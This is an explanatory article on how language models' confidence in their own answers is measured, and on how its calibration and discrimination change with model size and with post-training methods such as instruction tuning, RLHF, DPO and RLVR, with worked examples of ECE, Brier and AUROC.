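# How language models' prediction of their own correctness changes with scale and post-training

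## What it means for a model to predict its own correctness

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It can also estimate how likely its answer to a question is to be right. Researchers can take this estimate, the model's self-assessment, from its internal probabilities, a follow-up question, repeated answers or a percentage that the model writes out. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wrong answer can do harm when the model's confidence is high, but may still be useful when it is low, because the user can send the question to a stronger model or a person.

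Many studies borrow their methods from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. Some papers since then report that models assess themselves well, while others report gross overconfidence. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the studies test models at different stages of training, read out confidence in different ways, or use different scores.

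### From base model to released model

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. It continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. For example, it may well continue the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", since questions often come in lists (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

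Post-training is all training that comes after pretraining. Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), continues to train the model to predict the next token, but on a curated set of requests with good responses. After this training, a model asked for the capital of France replies that it is Paris.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole responses. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which one people prefer. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards what scores well. In symbols, training looks for the model π that maximizes

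$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where r(x,y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and the second term is a penalty for drifting away from π_ref, the model as it stood before this stage. A large β holds the model close to its starting point and a small one lets it chase reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective with fewer parts: it adjusts the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model.

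Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checker. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name. In its version, a response to a mathematics problem earns a fixed reward if its answer is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. A correct answer therefore earns the same reward whether the model gave it a probability of 0.3 or 0.95.

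Released models usually go through several of these stages, and the order varies. The Tülu 3 models went through instruction tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open models from Swiss public institutions that went through RLVR before DPO. Both projects published the model as it stood after each stage, so anyone can measure at which stage its confidence changed. Most developers publish far less. Lambert describes 2026 training recipes as varying widely, with some laboratories training about ten specialist models and then merging their skills into one. Comparing a base model with a released one measures the combined effect of all the stages, so that comparison alone cannot show which stage was responsible for a change.

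### Five read-outs of confidence

Kadavath and colleagues include the question "Who was the third president of the United States?" (Thomas Jefferson) in one of their prompts. There are five common ways to measure a model's confidence on a question like this, and they measure different things.

To measure **token-probability confidence**, the researcher labels the possible answers with letters, say (A) James Monroe, (B) Thomas Jefferson, (C) John Adams, and reads off the probability that the model gives to each letter as its next token. If "B" gets 0.7, the model's confidence in that answer is 0.7. Without the letters, the model could word the same answer as "Jefferson", "Thomas Jefferson" or "It was Thomas Jefferson", and the probability would be split among these wordings. Kadavath and colleagues found poorer calibration when the model had to write out the chosen option in full.

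**P(True)** is the probability a model assigns to "True" when a prompt shows it an answer it produced earlier and asks whether that answer is true or false. In a fuller version of the prompt, the model also sees several of its own attempts at the question. In one example, the question was who the third US president was, and the attempts were James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington. The model was then asked whether "James Monroe" was right. Because that answer is wrong, a good P(True) would be low. Showing the extra attempts clearly improved self-assessment on tasks with short answers, but helped less when the answer was a program or a worked solution.

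For **P(IK)**, short for "I know", the model predicts from the question alone whether it will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues trained the model to do this instead of prompting it. They added an extra output and trained it on questions the model had attempted 30 times, with the share of correct attempts as the target. With only the five attempts above, two of them correct, the target would be 0.4.

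**Semantic confidence** is the share of a model's sampled responses that give its most common answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) computes it by sampling many responses and having a second language model reduce each to a short answer, so that different wordings of the same answer count together. In this case it is also 0.4, because two of the five attempts gave the most common answer, Jefferson, and the calculation doesn't depend on whether that answer is correct. If three attempts had said Monroe and two Jefferson, semantic confidence would be 0.6 for a wrong answer, while the target for P(IK) would still be 0.4.

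**Verbalized confidence** is the confidence a model states when a prompt asks for it. ffrench-Constant and colleagues append a request for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100, and the model might return "Thomas Jefferson" and "95". In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) also tried phrases such as "almost certain", which they converted to numbers using a survey of 123 people. Verbalized confidence requires no access to the model's internals, so it works on commercial models that hide their token probabilities. But the "95" is generated text, and nothing in the procedure makes it match the 0.7 probability on the letter B or the two Jeffersons in five attempts.

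Labels in published tables do not always match these categories. For example, the "label probability" that Tian and colleagues report for closed models is a semantic confidence in the sense above, because they estimated it from ten sampled answers grouped by meaning.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its verbalized confidence is badly calibrated, or the reverse. Even for a fixed set of answers, the choice of measurement can change which of the two looks better, according to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026). A claim that a model is overconfident is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the confidence read-out.

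### Calibration and discrimination

Self-assessment can be good in two separate ways, one of which is calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives a confidence of 0.7 should be correct. Formally, Pr(right | confidence = c) = c for every value c that occurs. Nakkiran and colleagues stress that calibration depends on the set of questions, so the same model can be calibrated on trivia and badly calibrated on arithmetic.

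Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It depends only on how confidence ranks the answers. A model that gave every right answer 0.99 and every wrong answer 0.98 would discriminate perfectly, even though 0.98 is far too high a probability of correctness for the wrong answers.

Three scores cover most of the literature. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N answers into bins b of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

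$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

where n_b is the number of answers in the bin, acc(b) the share of them that are right and conf(b) their mean confidence. Zero is perfect. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each confidence c_i and its outcome z_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(c_i-z_i)^2$$

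Lower is better here too. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(c_{\text{right}}>c_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}}=c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

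Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and 40 of those are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.6, and 30 of those are right.

The 0.9 group has an accuracy of 0.8, so its gap is 0.1. The 0.6 group has no gap. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

The 40 right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each, and the 10 wrong ones contribute 0.81 each. The 30 right answers at 0.6 contribute 0.16 each, and the 20 wrong ones contribute 0.36 each. The total is 0.4 + 8.1 + 4.8 + 7.2 = 20.5, and dividing by the 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.205.

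AUROC compares each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 800 pairs (40 × 20). Another 1,000 pairs are ties (40 × 10 at 0.9 and 30 × 20 at 0.6), and each tie counts as half, which adds 500. The AUROC is 1,300 / 2,100, or about 0.62, which is not much better than the 0.5 expected from chance.

An ECE of 0.05 looks good compared with that. The table compares this model with three others that also get 70 of 100 questions right and differ only in their confidence in their answers.

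| Confidence attached to the 100 answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for 50 (40 right), 0.6 for 50 (30 right) | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| The same, with 0.9 lowered to 0.8 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 for right answers, 0.98 for wrong ones (one bin) | 0.287 | 0.288 | 1.00 |

A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and assigns 0.7 confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't help a user identify the 30 wrong answers. Tian and colleagues make the same point with a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions, reports 50% confidence each time, and has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero.

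Lowering the original model's 0.9 confidences to 0.8 fixes its calibration but does not change its AUROC. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the confidences leaves AUROC unchanged, so it cannot improve discrimination. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 for verbalized confidence and 0.63 to 0.75 for confidence computed from token probabilities. It treats this gap as the real difference between the two because no recalibration would close it.

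Real models' predictions can also rank questions well but be poorly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues trained a P(IK) predictor only on trivia questions and tested it on arithmetic. It did very well at separating the problems the model could solve from those it could not, with an AUROC of 0.928, but its Brier score was a poor 0.194. Adding arithmetic and other tasks to the training raised the AUROC only to 0.987 but cut the Brier score to 0.042. Most of the improvement in the Brier score probably came from better calibration, since the predictor already ranked the problems well.

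### What the scores leave out

The Brier score mixes both properties, and it also depends on how often the model is right. For a group of answers with confidence c and accuracy a, the mean squared error works out as

$$(c-a)^2+a(1-a)$$

The first part is the penalty for miscalibration and vanishes only when c = a. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true chance. The second part remains even with perfect calibration and is largest when accuracy is near one half. A model that guesses blindly among four options and reports 25% each time gets 0.1875, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues calculate for their baseline. That score is better than the 0.205 of the model above, which is right 70% of the time. Brier scores are therefore useful for comparing models with similar accuracy on the same questions, but can mislead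 in other comparisons.

A more mundane problem with ECE is that researchers compute it differently. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, and *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses fifteen.

The choice of bins can change ECE considerably. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, scored the verbalized confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For the same answers and confidences, ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width and 0.051 with ten bins of equal count. Using twenty bins of equal width raised it to 0.102. The instability is worst for verbalized confidence because models favour a few round numbers. In the same study, the three most frequent values made up between 78% and 92% of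 each model's reports, so a small shift in a bin's edge can move a large share of the answers into another bin. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists another drawback, which is that ECE tends to fall as the number of questions grows, even when the model's calibration stays the same. Accuracy also has a separate effect on ECE, which complicates comparisons between large and small models.

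If one paper reports an ECE of 0.05 and another reports 0.08, the difference may thus have nothing to do with the models. Comparisons within a study, where one team applied the same procedure throughout, are much safer. The label "AUC" also needs care, because in Tian and colleagues it means the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, not AUROC.

All three scores also require knowing whether each answer was right. This is easy to determine for multiple-choice questions but often harder for free-text answers. Tian and colleagues used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 to judge whether a free-text response matched the reference answer. Any grading mistake then counts as an error in the model's confidence.

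A model's self-assessment might change with its size, usually counted in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and with post-training. Does a larger base model give confidences that are better calibrated, better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, or both? If instruction tuning, RLHF, DPO or RLVR alters a model's confidence, which read-outs does it alter, and does it destroy the information about correctness or only distort the confidence values?

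## Base models of different sizes compared

Larger image classifiers had turned out to be worse calibrated than smaller ones, so in 2020 researchers had reason to expect the same of language models. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) compared two early pretrained models, BERT and RoBERTa, with two networks that had no such pretraining. BERT and RoBERTa had 110 million parameters each, while the other two had only 382,000 and 4 million. All four learned three classification tasks, and a model's confidence was the probability it assigned to the label it chose.

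On SWAG, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a sentence, RoBERTa had an ECE of 0.018, compared with 0.060 and 0.070 for the small networks. On HellaSWAG, a harder test that none of the models had been trained on, RoBERTa's ECE rose to 0.119 and the smallest network's rose to 0.404. However, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the smallest network had the lowest ECE of the four models, at 0.010. The larger models' better results can't be attributed to size, because those models also had a different architecture and were trained on far more text. RoBERTa had a lower ECE than BERT, a model of the same size, on all three training tasks, which Desai and Durrett attribute to RoBERTa's more thorough pretraining.

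Two other studies compared model sizes more directly. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that the largest version of the question-answering model T5, with 11 billion parameters, was usually both more accurate and better calibrated than a smaller one. *Uncertainty Quantification with Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) compared a smaller and a larger version of each of five models. The larger versions had lower ECE on unfamiliar data but slightly higher ECE on data like their training data, except in commonsense reasoning. In most of this early work, researchers fine-tuned the model for the task first, so the results provide little evidence about what pretraining alone produces.

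### Choosing among given answers

Kadavath and colleagues studied base models, apart from a brief test of RLHF models. They used four sizes (800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters), each trained with the same recipe on 850 billion tokens of text. They left out smaller models because these did badly on many of the tests.

The first tests used every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large, varied collection of tests, with the options labelled by letter. Larger models gave their chosen letter a probability closer to the frequency with which that letter was right, so expected calibration error (ECE) fell with size. The largest models were well calibrated even with no solved examples in the prompt (zero-shot), and adding five before the question (few-shot) lowered ECE further. Large models were also well calibrated on MMLU, on TruthfulQA, which is somewhat adversarial,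 and on LogiQA, a logical-reasoning test that was hard for them.

Accuracy and calibration both improved with size. But Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and ECE across the BIG-Bench tasks, which counts against the simplest version of the explanation that larger models are better calibrated because they get more answers right.

A model can choose among listed options by comparing them, without judging whether any of them is right. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" requires that harder judgement. This change sharply reduced accuracy on MMLU and made calibration on that option much worse. Even the 52B model chose "none of the above" too rarely, and including twenty solved examples in the prompt did not help.

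Asking about one answer at a time worked better than including a "none of the above" option. For each BIG-Bench question, the researchers took the right answer and a random wrong one and asked the models whether each was true or false. ECE again fell with size, and the 52B model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. This task also requires judging each answer on its own, so the trouble with "none of the above" may have come more from the unusual option than from difficulty making that judgement.

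### Judging the model's own answers

A model's own wrong answer is often harder to dismiss than a random wrong option, because the model gave it enough probability to produce it. Kadavath and colleagues had each model answer questions freely, then measured P(True) for its answers. The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia), LAMBADA (filling in a missing word in a passage), arithmetic, GSM8K (school math word problems) and HumanEval (writing short Python programs).

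Zero-shot P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically near 50%, though the 52B model's values still noticeably separated right answers from wrong ones. On arithmetic, almost every answer, right or wrong, got a P(True) above 50%. Adding examples from the same task improved calibration more than AUROC.

P(True) generally improved with model size, as measured by AUROC. The largest model got its best Brier scores when it was shown both twenty examples and several of its own attempts.

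Brier scores, however, are a poor guide to the size trend. On HumanEval, arithmetic and GSM8K, they did not improve with size as expected, because the small models got almost everything wrong. A model that is right 2% of the time can give every answer a 0.02 probability of being correct and get an excellent Brier score of about 0.02, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The small models' calibration curves on these tasks also looked good only because their predictions were trivial.

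As a model grows, it gets better at judging answers, but its own answers become harder to judge. Kadavath and colleagues had models of each size judge answers from models of every other size. Larger models were better judges, but answers from small models were easier to sort into right and wrong, whichever model judged them. AUROC on a model's own answers still rose with size, so the improvement in judgement outweighed the added difficulty.

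*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) later found the same difficulty with 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Verifiers were less likely to reject a wrong answer when a stronger model had written it. All the models had been instruction-tuned, so the effect isn't limited to base models.

On one task, the coding benchmark HumanEval, the entropy of a model's answers became a worse predictor of correctness as models grew. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each question and computed their entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over different answers. They expected entropy to be lower when the model could answer correctly. Its AUROC fell with size because the larger models wrote many different programs that were all correct.

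In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) measured a model's uncertainty in question answering by adding up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning before computing the entropy. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the ordinary entropy is 0.94 but the entropy over meanings is 0.33. On OPT, a family of base models, this semantic entropy predicted whether trivia answers were correct better than P(True) at 30 billion parameters, and its advantage over the alternatives grew with model size.

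The gain in discrimination from size alone can be modest. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) reports AUROCs for seven uncertainty measures on OPT models. On TriviaQA, each measure's AUROC was only 0.025 to 0.036 higher with the 30-billion-parameter model than with the 2.7-billion-parameter one. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC rose for most measures but fell for one, from 0.611 to 0.517.

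### Predicting success from the question alone

When Kadavath and colleagues trained and tested P(IK) on trivia, the larger models were very well calibrated and the smallest had higher calibration error. They then tested the trivia-trained predictors on arithmetic, Python programs and LAMBADA. AUROC generally rose with size, but the predictors were often poorly calibrated on these new tasks. On LAMBADA, even the 52B predictor gave uniformly low values, with an AUROC of 0.606 and a Brier score of 0.431, which is worse than the 0.25 that results from always reporting 0.5. Training on all four kinds of task raised the AUROC to 0.853 and lowered the Brier score to 0.108.

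P(IK) might predict correctness only because it reflects how hard a question is for any model. Researchers tested this with two 12B models, A and B, that had the same architecture but different pretraining data. On the 650 trivia questions that only A got right, P(IK) averaged 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On the 826 that only B got right, it averaged 0.477 for B and 0.408 for A. Each model had the higher average on the questions it alone got right, which would not happen if P(IK) measured only general difficulty, so P(IK) carried some information about the particular model. The differences are only five to seven percentage points, though, and general difficulty may well account for much of the remaining information in P(IK).

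P(IK) also changed with added context in the prompt, although the models had been trained to predict it from questions alone. The 52B model estimated an 18% chance that it would correctly name the state whose rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. When a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, the estimate rose to 78%. Hints towards the solution of a mathematics problem also raised P(IK). Incorrect hints had this effect too, but less strongly than correct ones.

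### Pythia and other model families

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared model sizes in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* using Pythia, a family of eight open models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same text in the same order, and their developers published checkpoints, which are copies of each model saved during training. The study measured confidence as the probability a model assigned to the token it predicted.

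On ordinary text, every Pythia model had an ECE below 0.1, and size made little difference. But on a test of factual knowledge, where the model had to produce the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, larger models were clearly more accurate and better calibrated.

On MMLU, expected calibration error (ECE) fell steadily with size, even though all eight models answered only slightly better than chance. It fell because the larger models gave the answer letters they chose probabilities in a lower and narrower range.

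If two models both get 26% of four-option questions right, one with an average confidence of 45% has an ECE of at least 0.19, while one with an average confidence of 30% can have an ECE as low as 0.04. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models were more aware of their own limits. But a model that spread its probability almost evenly over the four letters for every question would also have a low ECE at this accuracy, and its AUROC might be no better than chance. Accuracy and ECE alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

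The checkpoints of the 1.4B model showed a similar pattern. On ordinary text, ECE dropped very early in training and then stayed low while accuracy kept rising, so a model can be well calibrated long before its accuracy stops improving. On MMLU, accuracy barely changed, while ECE kept falling until the last checkpoint, where it rose. Zhu and colleagues mention overfitting as a possible cause, but Pythia has no later checkpoints to test this.

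Calibration also improved steadily with size in Llama 2, OPT and FLAN-T5 (which is instruction-tuned). Some models in the original LLaMA family didn't follow this trend, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign that factors other than size affect calibration.

Answer length is one possible factor. *LitCab* (2023) found that larger LLaMA models had better ECE and Brier scores than smaller ones on short answers, but not necessarily on longer ones. It also found that GPT2-XL (1.5B) scored better on both measures than LLaMA-30B, although its answers were less accurate. Low accuracy may explain part of GPT2-XL's good Brier score, as it did for the small models on HumanEval.

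*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) examines a related question, whether a base model's uncertainty while writing longer text matches its average loss on human text. In the models tested, uncertainty was much higher than the loss, and the gap widened as the text went on. The gap shrank so slowly with scale that reducing it tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data. A model could fail this test of how well it matches human text and still judge correctly whether its answers are right.

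The evidence that larger base models are better calibrated therefore comes mainly from token probabilities for short answers. But Nakkiran and colleagues found no significant effect of size on the calibration of semantic confidence.

### Does verification improve faster than generation?

Kadavath and colleagues compared each model's accuracy over all its answers with its accuracy over those to which it gave a P(True) above 0.5. The difference grew with model size, which suggested to them that verification improves faster than generation.

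The growing difference is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model always accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so that its ability to verify never changes. The benefit of filtering still depends on how many of its answers are right to begin with:

| Right among all answers | Right among accepted answers | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 12 |
| 30% | 63% | 33 |
| 50% | 80% | 30 |
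| 80% | 94% | 14 |

Raising accuracy from 5% to 30% nearly triples the gain even if verification does not improve. AUROC does not depend on the share of right answers in this way, so its rise with model size is better evidence that verification improved. It is harder to say whether verification improved faster than generation, because the two have no common scale.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, tested the idea more directly on base models. A model wrote 128 answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers kept the answers with good scores. They called the resulting gain in accuracy the generation-verification gap. On mathematics problems, this gap did not grow steadily with the computing power used in pretraining. The relative gap divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement, so a rise from 40% to 45% counts as a twelfth and a rise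 from 90% to 95% as a half. It did grow with computing power, but only with certain ways of scoring, such as having the model reason before giving a mark out of ten. Whether verification improves faster than generation therefore depends on which of the two measures one prefers.

The smallest models gained nothing from filtering under nearly every scoring method. Even on small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, only the largest models benefited. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles and gained 17 points from filtering, while the versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing.

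For factual questions, Song and colleagues found almost no gap at any size. Qwen-2's accuracy on Natural Questions, a factual question-answering test, reached 41% at 72 billion parameters, but filtering by the probability of "Correct" never added a full point. This seems to contradict Kadavath and colleagues, who successfully filtered a 52B model's trivia answers using its own judgments.

The two studies filter differently, however. Kadavath and colleagues discarded answers with a low P(True) to any question, so the filter could succeed just by dropping questions that the model was likely to get wrong. Song and colleagues chose among several answers to each question and measured the gain within that question. A model might be good at recognizing the questions it will probably get wrong and still be unable to pick the right answer from its own attempts.

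In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and tested them throughout training. The models could recognize a fact as true before they could produce it. With more training, their ability to produce it usually caught up, and it did so sooner in larger models. However, the models were judging answers that the researchers supplied, which may be easier than judging their own.

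*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found no simple relation between parameter count and the quality of self-verification in recent open models. Self-verification improved from the 1.5B to the 7B version of Qwen, but an 8B model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was less reliable than the 7B Qwen. These two models also differ in family and post-training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

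## Why next-token training produces calibrated answers

Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts the next token. That score does not directly measure whether answers to questions are correct, so it is not obvious why the share of a model's responses that agree on an answer should match the chance that the answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that if a model's confidence in its answers were systematically off, a simple adjustment to its output would lower its loss, and pretraining is good at finding such adjustments. Their argument also implies conditions under which calibration may fail, which they tested on dozens of models.

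### From wordings to answers

Let B be a function that takes a question and a response and returns the answer that the response gives. For the question "What is the capital of France?", it puts "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" into one class. Adding up the probabilities within each class turns the language model into a classifier:

$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{y\,:\,B(x,y)=k}p(y\mid x)$$

where x is the question, y a possible response and k a class of answers. Semantic confidence is the largest of these sums. The classifier is right on a question if its most probable class is the true answer, so accuracy here means the accuracy of a vote among many responses, which can be much higher than the accuracy of one response. Calibration has its usual meaning, with the probability of the top class as the confidence.

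B can group responses by properties other than meaning. A model may be calibrated under one grouping and badly calibrated under another, and the theory is meant to predict which groupings the model will be calibrated under. Multiple-choice questions are a special case in which each group contains a single letter.

### The saving that a miscalibrated model passes up

Suppose that whenever a model's top class has a probability of 0.7, it is right only 60% of the time. One could multiply the probability of every response in that class by 0.643 and then rescale all the responses so that they again add up to 1. This lowers the top class from 0.7 to 0.6 and raises everything else from 0.3 to 0.4 in total. The true response becomes less probable in the 60% of cases where the top class is right, and more probable in the other 40%. The average change in log loss is

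$$0.6\ln\frac{0.7}{0.6}+0.4\ln\frac{0.3}{0.4}\approx-0.023$$

The loss on these questions falls, although the model has not learned a single new fact.

The same reasoning works at every level of confidence. Let c be the model's semantic confidence and z the outcome, 1 if the top class is right and 0 if it is wrong. An adjustment assigns a number τ(c) between −1 and 1 to each confidence level and multiplies the probabilities of the top class by e^τ(c). In the example, τ(0.7) is about −0.44. As one begins to apply an adjustment, the loss changes at the rate

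$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,\tau(c)\,(c-z)\,]$$

This rate is zero for every possible τ only if the average outcome at each confidence level c equals c, which is the definition of calibration. The loss is convex in the strength of the adjustment, so if a weak adjustment does not help, a strong one will not help either. A model is therefore perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment lowers its loss. Nakkiran and colleagues call the absence of any helpful adjustment local loss optimality, and they prove that it is equivalent to calibration for any model, any grouping B and any distribution of questions.

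The idea comes from *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), which studied predictors of yes-or-no outcomes. It showed that the amount by which simple post-processing can reduce the loss gives both an upper and a lower bound on the calibration error. Nakkiran and colleagues extend this to many classes. For log loss, their bound means that if the calibration error is δ, such post-processing can reduce the loss by at least 2δ², or 0.02 for the error of 0.1 in the example.

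Correcting a calibration error reduces the loss by an amount that depends on the square of the error, so the pressure towards calibration fades quickly as a model approaches it. If the top class were right 68% of the time instead of 60%, correcting the error would reduce the loss by only about 0.001. The theory is a reason to expect small calibration errors in base models, but not perfect calibration.

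### Looking ahead before the first word

The equivalence alone doesn't explain what training does, so Nakkiran and colleagues also assume that no adjustment a base model could easily learn would improve it much. This is much weaker than assuming that the model is as good as it could be, since it may still not know many facts.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, provide some support for the theory at the level of single tokens. They took 45 models with 7 million to 72 billion parameters and fitted corrections that adjusted each model's next-token probabilities without taking the text as input. On text not used for fitting, no correction reduced a model's loss by more than 0.34%. They did not test more elaborate corrections, which might reduce the loss further, or adjustments to whole answers, which are what the theory concerns.

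Adjusting whole answers is harder because a model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to change the probability of the first token, before it has settled on a wording. Nakkiran and colleagues show what the change must be:

$$p'(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\;\propto\;p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\,\bigl[\,1+(e^{\tau(c)}-1)\,g_i\,\bigr]$$

Here g_i is the probability that the response will end up in the top class, given everything written up to and including token y_i. In the running example, with Paris as the top class at 0.7, the adjustment treats three possible first tokens as follows:

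| First token | Chance that the response will say Paris | Effect on the token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 1 | Multiplied by 0.86 |
| "Rome" | 0 | Multiplied by 1.33 |
| "It" | 0.7 | Unchanged |

A response that begins with "It" does not yet give an answer, so the correction happens at a later token. To make the correction, the model has to estimate which answer its response will give, but it does not have to determine whether Paris is correct.

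Such an estimate seems easy for a question like this one, but it may be impossible for a long calculation, because the model can't tell what it will conclude until it has done the work. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore propose that a base model should be calibrated on a set of questions if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. Testing this condition doesn't require an answer key.

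The parts of the argument have different standing:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its confidences lowers its loss | Proved |
| Pretraining leaves no easily learned saving untaken | Assumed; a related theorem covers a simpler kind of training |
| A model that can predict its own answers can easily learn the adjustment | Conjectured; the proof shows that a small circuit can compute the adjustment from those predictions, not that training will find it |

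The theory also assumes that the questions resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised if calibration failed on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, though Kadavath and colleagues found their large models well calibrated on its multiple-choice form. The theory covers only the top answer. Calibrating the probability of every possible answer would take more adjustments than any model could be expected to learn.

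The loss argument also doesn't guarantee good discrimination. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a predictor that is perfectly calibrated even though it ignores the text and always gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the language.

### Testing the theory

Nakkiran and colleagues draw three predictions from the theory. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. Models trained with RLHF, DPO or RLVR may not be, because those methods do not minimize log loss on text. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, may make even base models miscalibrated, because the model can't predict its final answer before it writes the reasoning.

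The researchers ran more than 650 evaluations on base and post-trained models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models. Each prompt contained five solved examples and asked the model to answer in a word or phrase, to answer in a full sentence or, on the mathematics sets only, to reason in writing before answering. They sampled 50 responses to each question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered. They measured calibration with SmoothECE, a version of ECE that replaces the bins with a smooth average.

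Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a phrase or a sentence. This held even on competition mathematics, where an immediate answer is often little better than a guess. The Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.017 and 0.031 on OpenMathInstruct. Of the three predictions, this one was the strongest test of the theory, since widespread miscalibration would have counted heavily against it.

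Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence. This agrees with the theory but is weaker evidence for it, because well-calibrated chat models would not have refuted it. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after such training, but does not rule it out. Its explanation for the overconfidence is also brief, and is that training to maximize reward favours concentrating on one answer.

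Comparing versions of one model helps narrow down the cause of miscalibration. The Zephyr project published two versions of the base model Mistral-7B, one with instruction tuning and another with instruction tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was substantially miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only instruction tuning were better calibrated. The theory can explain this because instruction tuning minimizes the same log loss as pretraining, and DPO does not. However, the DPO stage also used different data, and the comparison covers only one lineage of 7-billion-parameter models. Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the loss of calibration to "RL instruction-tuning" in the November 2025 version of their paper, but to "instruction-tuning procedures" in the 2026 conference version. The later wording is broader than the Mistral result alone would suggest.

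### When the model reasons first

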